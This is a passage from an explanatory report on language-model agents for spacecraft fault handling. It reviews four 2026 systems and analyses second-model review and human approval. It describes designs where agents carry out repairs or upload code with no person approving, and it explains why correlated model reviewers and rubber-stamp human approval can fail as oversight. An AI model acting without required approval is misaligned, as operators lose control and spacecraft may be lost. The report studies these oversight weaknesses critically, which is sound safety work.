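A limited receiver would keep most of the benefits of both designs. It could accept only a few authenticated commands, such as those to stop Solo, enter safe mode or silence the transmitter. The spacecraft would ignore everything else, including routine commands that people might get wrong. If AstroForge never sent any of these commands, Autonomy-1 would still have completed its mission without one.

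The economic argument hardly changes this. In a hypothetical fleet of 20 spacecraft costing $10 million each, a separate $1 million ground team for each would cost $20 million. If those teams together saved one spacecraft, the company would lose $10 million by employing them. It could avoid that loss by dropping the separate teams while keeping the receivers. One small team on call for the whole fleet, at $2 million, would pay for itself on average if it had a 20% chance of saving one spacecraft.

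## Language-model agents for spacecraft faults

Learned monitors work on streams of numbers, but much of what people know about a fault is in words: manuals, failure reports, source code, or a crew member's account of what she smelled. A large language model, which is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can take all of these as input. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are programs it can call, such as a search of old fault reports or a command that restarts a unit. The model uses the result of each call to choose the next step.

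Four systems from 2026 use language models to handle spacecraft faults. They range from an assistant that answers an engineer's questions to agents that upload new code without human approval, and none has flown.

### SpaceHMchat: an assistant for satellite power systems

Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era*, expect constellations of thousands of satellites, with too few senior experts to look after them. Their system, SpaceHMchat, lets a junior operator on the ground ask for each step of an investigation by typing a question:

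1. To identify what the power system is doing, the model follows a decision tree that engineers wrote into its instructions. If the solar panel voltage is above 1 volt, for example, the satellite is in sunlight.
2. To find anomalies, it runs a conventional detection program that the operator has selected.
3. To locate the fault, a smaller language model, which the developers trained further on labelled examples, names a fault type.
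4. To suggest maintenance, it searches a library of failure reports and design documents, then summarises possible causes, risks and remedies.

The group built a ground copy of a satellite power system, with 33 sensors, and injected 17 types of fault:

| Step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operating state | 50 tasks | All 50 correct |
| Anomaly detection | 50 tasks | Program ran at the first attempt in 49, and in all 50 after a retry |
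| Fault location | More than 85,000 samples | 89.43% correct |
| Maintenance advice | 50 tasks with 965 citations | All 50 answers counted as helpful, and 939 citations led to a document |

Only the third row measures diagnosis. A few lines of ordinary code could follow the decision tree in the first step. The second row shows that the model can start a detection program, but Di and colleagues give no score for the anomalies found, because those depend on the program. In the third step, the model was wrong on about 9,000 samples. The instructions also listed the possible faults, so the test does not show how the model would handle an unlisted one.

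The evaluation compared the system with similar language models that lacked its added instructions, training and tools. Those models could not open the data files, so they were bound to fail at anomaly detection. A conventional fault-classification program would have been a more useful comparison in the third step.

SpaceHMchat also explains its answers, and one published explanation shows why an operator should check them. The satellite was in shadow, and the current from battery pack 2 read zero while packs 3 and 4 supplied 0.34 and 0.35 amps. The model's diagnosis was an open circuit in pack 2, with the other two packs carrying the load. At 16.4 volts, those two packs supply about 11 watts, but the same answer gives the power as 16.8 watts. Another pack may have supplied the rest, since the operator later mentions five. The figures would also fit a healthy pack 2 with a failed current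 sensor, but the explanation doesn't mention this possibility. Unlike a rational agent's record of its reasons, a language model's explanation is itself generated text and may not describe what determined the answer.

The maintenance advice was broad. For the open battery pack, it listed eight possible causes and eight remedies, including replacement using a robotic arm or during a spacewalk. An operator would still have to work out which applied to the satellite.

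Di and colleagues reject a fully autonomous agent for now, because spacecraft need high reliability and people must stay responsible and in control. Their system therefore advises ground staff, who decide what to do. The tests did not measure how often operators noticed a wrong answer.

### PHOENIX: a repair model aboard a CubeSat

*PHOENIX* (Islam and Moraliyage, 2026) proposes a much more independent system for CubeSats, satellites about the size of a shoebox. A CubeSat in low orbit is out of radio contact for about 85 minutes of each 96-minute orbit. The satellite would carry a language model with just over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), which is small by current standards.

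The model would read the sensors every few seconds and account for the satellite's position in its orbit. For example, a drop in battery voltage is normal when the satellite enters the Earth's shadow but suspicious 20 minutes after it returns to sunlight. When the model found an anomaly, the software would compare its description with those of earlier faults. If the similarity score reached 0.92, the satellite would apply the stored repair at once. Otherwise the model would work out a new repair, the satellite would carry it out, and the software would store it.

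At the next contact, the satellite would send a short report of the faults it had repaired, the faults it expected and those it could not resolve. Six agents on the ground would then divide the work of assessing the report, diagnosing the remaining faults and writing commands. A safety agent would check each command and a supervisor agent would approve it, all within a contact of five to ten minutes.

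Almost none of this has been built yet. Islam and Moraliyage prepared the data and simulated the store of repairs on 118 anomalies from the European telemetry benchmark. They had not trained the onboard model, so the detection score in their comparison is a target. Their estimate that the satellite could hold back 98.2% of its readings comes from the share of the record that engineers had labelled as normal. A real detector would have to identify those readings itself.

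In the simulation, about 62% of anomalies after the first 30 days matched an earlier one. Reusing the stored repairs would save an estimated 439 joules over all 118 anomalies, enough to run the model at 3 watts for less than two and a half minutes. The stored repairs would be more useful for their speed than for the energy they save.

But a match shows only that two descriptions are similar, so the same repair may not work. A short circuit and a badly pointed solar panel, for example, can both cause low battery voltage. The published procedure also stores each new repair as soon as the satellite has applied it, without checking that it worked. Suppose a faulty temperature sensor leads the model to switch off a healthy heater. The satellite would store that response and repeat it whenever the false reading returned, without consulting the model again. Checking the result before storing the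 repair would prevent some of these repeated mistakes.

This design does not require a person to approve any action. Onboard repairs take effect before any report of them reaches the ground, and the supervisor on the ground is another language model. Neither arrangement has been tested.

### The suspected ammonia leak

On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the International Space Station indicated that ammonia, a toxic coolant, might be leaking into the cabin. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew withdrew to the Russian segment. Controllers on Earth noticed that the usual signs of a leak were missing, traced the alarm to a data-handling unit, and cleared the alarm by restarting the unit. A crew on the way to Mars could not rely on such help, because a signal can take up to 22 minutes each way.

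Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, designed an agent to help such a crew sort out the evidence. The language model talks with the crew and proposes what to find out next. Ordinary programs with fixed rules keep the record, rank the explanations, check permissions and carry out procedures. Their Mars scenario runs as follows:

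1. Pre-approved software isolates the ventilation and the crew moves to a safe area.
2. The diagnostic program ranks three explanations: a real leak, a false indication, and another problem in the thermal control system.
3. The agent asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noises. Nobody did, which makes a leak less likely, but the module stays isolated.
4. The diagnostic program asks for a measurement near the suspect heat exchanger. A robot already in the module finds no ammonia and no visible damage.
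5. Separate diagnostics show that the data-handling unit is in an inconsistent state. A false indication becomes the leading explanation.
6. The agent presents a prepared restart procedure. Once the crew approves it, a fixed program restarts the unit and the alarm clears.
7. The module stays closed until an independent measurement of the cabin air and the crew's confirmation.

Lopez-Francos and colleagues give no probabilities, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate how the ranking could change. Suppose the crew would fail to notice a real leak 40% of the time, and the robot would miss it 10% of the time because the gas had not reached its sensor. Without a leak, neither finds anything. The data-handling unit is in the inconsistent state in 90% of false indications and in 10% of the other cases.

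| Explanation | At the alarm | After the crew's answers | After the robot's reading | After the unit's diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real leak | 70% | 48% | 9% | 1.5% |
| False indication | 20% | 34% | 61% | 93% |
| Other thermal problem | 10% | 17% | 30% | 5% |

A 1.5% chance of toxic air is low enough to justify restarting a data unit but too high to justify opening the hatch. The design therefore separates actions that gather information from actions that change the spacecraft. The agent can choose information requests from a fixed list, subject to permission checks, but it cannot restart the unit or declare the fault resolved. When no crew is aboard, only pre-approved, reversible changes may run automatically.

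Lopez-Francos and colleagues demonstrated the sequence once, from alarm to restart. A wheeled robot drove to a mock heat exchanger and took real photographs, but the experimenters supplied artificial telemetry and an artificial ammonia reading, which were the decisive evidence. They did not compare the agent with another system, and they left measuring its accuracy to future work. They also describe how the agent would investigate a damaged power connector at a lunar base, but they did not implement that scenario.

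In the demonstration, the software restarted the mock unit after the crew explicitly approved the proposal. The crew could also have changed, refused or postponed it, but the published run covers only an approval. The run also did not include missing or conflicting evidence.

### SatMend: repairing software between contacts

SatMend is the only one of the four systems whose agents carried out repairs in a large test. In *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents on the ground repair applications on a group of satellites that share one relay, called the gateway. Each agent receives the alerts, the source code, a description of what each application should do, a map of which applications depend on others, and the contact schedule. It has tools to inspect an application, edit and test code, restart a program, restore its configuration, and upload a new version.

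An alert may come from a healthy application that depends on a broken one. In one recorded session, the gateway's file manager passed only one of five checks, and the fault cut off the satellites behind the gateway. The agent corrected two versions of the file manager, tested each and uploaded the gateway's version first. The gateway was working again after 27.9 seconds. The agent then checked the other alerts and found that one application had recovered without a repair, while another still needed the second patch.

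The test used components from F Prime, NASA's open-source flight software, on a ground computer with simulated radio links. Its six configurations had 16 to 64 satellites each. Every satellite had one faulty application, for a total of 224 across the configurations. The ground had 90 seconds of contact at the start, with a second window in two configurations, and repairs had to finish within 600 seconds. All the methods with language models used the same model.

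| Method | Applications restored, out of 224 |
|---|---|
| SatMend | 192 |
| RepairAgent | 124 |
| SWE-Search | 115 |
| Agentless | 77 |
| SWE-agent | 40 |
| Fixed table of restarts and configuration repairs | 36 |
| Restart only | 18 |

The 224 faults were copies of only five repair problems, three in code and two in an application's state or configuration. The totals therefore show how well the methods delivered repairs across many satellites, but reveal little about how many kinds of fault they could handle. The comparison also appears to include only one run per method in each configuration, although a language model can give different answers to the same question.

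SatMend led mostly because it was faster. Whenever another language-model method failed to repair a code fault, it had produced a fix that passed the tests but not delivered it in time. When the researchers replayed the same plans with 270 seconds of initial contact, RepairAgent's average recovery rate rose from 62.2% to 84.6%, and SatMend's from 91.7% to 95.8%.

All 32 of SatMend's failures were in the 64-satellite configuration with a faulty gateway. The affected applications had correct code and needed only a restart or a restored configuration. SatMend never tried to recover 16 of them, and it tried but failed to recover the other 16. The fixed table fixed every fault of this kind in the three configurations with a working gateway, but none when the gateway was faulty. Running the table after SatMend had repaired the gateway might have saved some of the 32 applications, but the researchers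 did not test that combination.

SatMend's agent can send new code to the satellites without human approval if the code passes the automatic tests. Remote Agent's overnight patch, by contrast, needed the project's approval and did not get it.

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues held back all code uploads until the last fix in each run had been tested. Five of the six configurations recovered fewer applications, and in one the number fell from 32 to eight. Human review would cause a similar delay, so it might also reduce the number recovered. But the experimenters chose the 600-second deadline, and a real satellite with a broken file manager could often wait for the next contact. Review would then interrupt service for some hours but would be unlikely to lead to the loss of the satellite.

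### What has run in orbit

As far as published accounts show, no language-model agent has had the authority to choose and carry out a fault recovery in flight. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes the closest precedent, an experiment on the International Space Station in which a language model supervised a learned temperature controller but did not diagnose faults. At first the model's answers came too slowly for the rapid heating and cooling in each orbit. After Mousist matched its timing to the length of the orbit, the system broke its limits less often than the baseline did.

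Some ground prototypes leave fault detection to software other than the language model. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a lander on an icy moon such as Europa, where contact with Earth might be possible for only about 40 of every 85 hours. Language models help choose where to take samples and direct the science work. A separate program, MONSID, detects and locates faults using a model of the lander, and the executive selects the recovery. The group tested the system on a lander testbed at JPL, aiming for it to recover without human help where possible.

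The Aerospace Corporation and Google Public Sector have built a more cautious tool for operators of large constellations. The tool combines telemetry, payload status and ground station data in one view and looks for unusual patterns that fixed thresholds might miss, according to *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. Operators evaluate its recommendations and decide how to respond. It is an early proof of concept, and the article gives no test results.

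### Review by a second model

Developers often propose a second language model to check the first, as in PHOENIX. As with ASE's layers of checks, this works best if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each model must say whether to carry out a repair, and each is wrong in a proportion p of cases. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

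With p = 0.1, 1,000 proposed repairs would turn out as follows:

| | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| One right and one wrong | 180 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% |

The correlated models agree more often, but the answers they agree on are wrong five times as often. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that a review works.

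Shared training data can cause such a correlation. All six of PHOENIX's ground agents are built on the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and then trained separately for their roles. They also work from the same report, which the onboard model wrote. If that report leaves out a reading or accepts a false one, the safety agent has no independent way to notice. Using a different language model would reduce the correlation from shared training data, but the safety agent would still depend on the report. To check it, the agent would need other evidence, such as raw telemetry or a second sensor.

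*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) measured agreement among three language models on ten written anomaly scenarios, each with a fixed list of possible decisions. The 180 answers came from repeating the same ten scenarios, and ten scenarios are too few to estimate how often the models would make the same dangerous mistake.

SatMend's review is stronger in this respect because its executor builds the code and runs it. A program that doesn't move a file will fail the test, even if the patch looks plausible to a language model. However, the tests cover only the functions someone thought to check.

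### Human approval

The other common assurance is that a person will confirm each action. The four systems differ widely on this:

| System | Built and measured | Only proposed | Who must approve an action | Did the tests examine approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceHMchat | All four steps, on data from a ground rig | Future agents that send commands | Ground staff | No |
| PHOENIX | Data preparation and a simulated store of repairs | The onboard model and six ground agents | Nobody for onboard repairs, two agents for ground commands | No |
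| Ammonia triage | One full run with mock equipment | Use on a spacecraft, and the lunar connector case | The crew | One approval, no refusal |
| SatMend | Repairs on a simulated constellation | Adaptive scheduling of repairs | Nobody, once the automatic tests pass | No approval step |

A short contact may not leave an operator enough time to approve an agent's proposal. In an eight-minute contact, for example, SpaceHMchat at its measured speeds would take 49 seconds to locate the fault and about two minutes and seven seconds to retrieve maintenance advice. That would leave about five minutes to receive the telemetry, check the answer, make a decision and send a command. If the fault can wait, the operator can study the proposal between contacts.

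The person also needs evidence beyond the agent's summary. Lopez-Francos and colleagues keep the robot's original images and record the source of each observation, so the crew or ground team can check the explanation. In SpaceHMchat's tests, 26 of the 965 citations did not lead directly to a document. The developers found the content in their library, but an operator in a hurry might not find it.

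A person reviewing an agent's proposal has to be able to refuse it, and whether that is realistic depends on what happens after a refusal. In the ammonia case, the crew can refuse the restart and stay out of the module while they gather more evidence. If a battery is running down and the only proposal is to switch off a heater, refusing without an alternative may lead to the loss of the spacecraft. Preparing a safe response in advance gives the person more freedom to refuse.

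A record of successful approvals does not show that an operator's review works. If an agent is right in 95% of cases and the operator approves everything, 95% of the approved actions will be right, the same as with no review. Researchers could test the review by mixing right proposals with proposals known to be wrong. SpaceHMchat's thousands of incorrect diagnoses would provide realistic wrong proposals.

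Such a test would have to count both the wrong repairs that operators approve and the right ones they refuse. Suppose operators refuse 80% of wrong repairs but also 10% of right ones. In 1,000 faults, an agent that is right 95% of the time would propose 50 wrong repairs, and the operators would stop 40 of them. They would also refuse 95 repairs that would have worked. Their review is worthwhile when a wrong repair could destroy the spacecraft and a refusal loses only a few hours of observations, but not when the fault will soon destroy the spacecraft.
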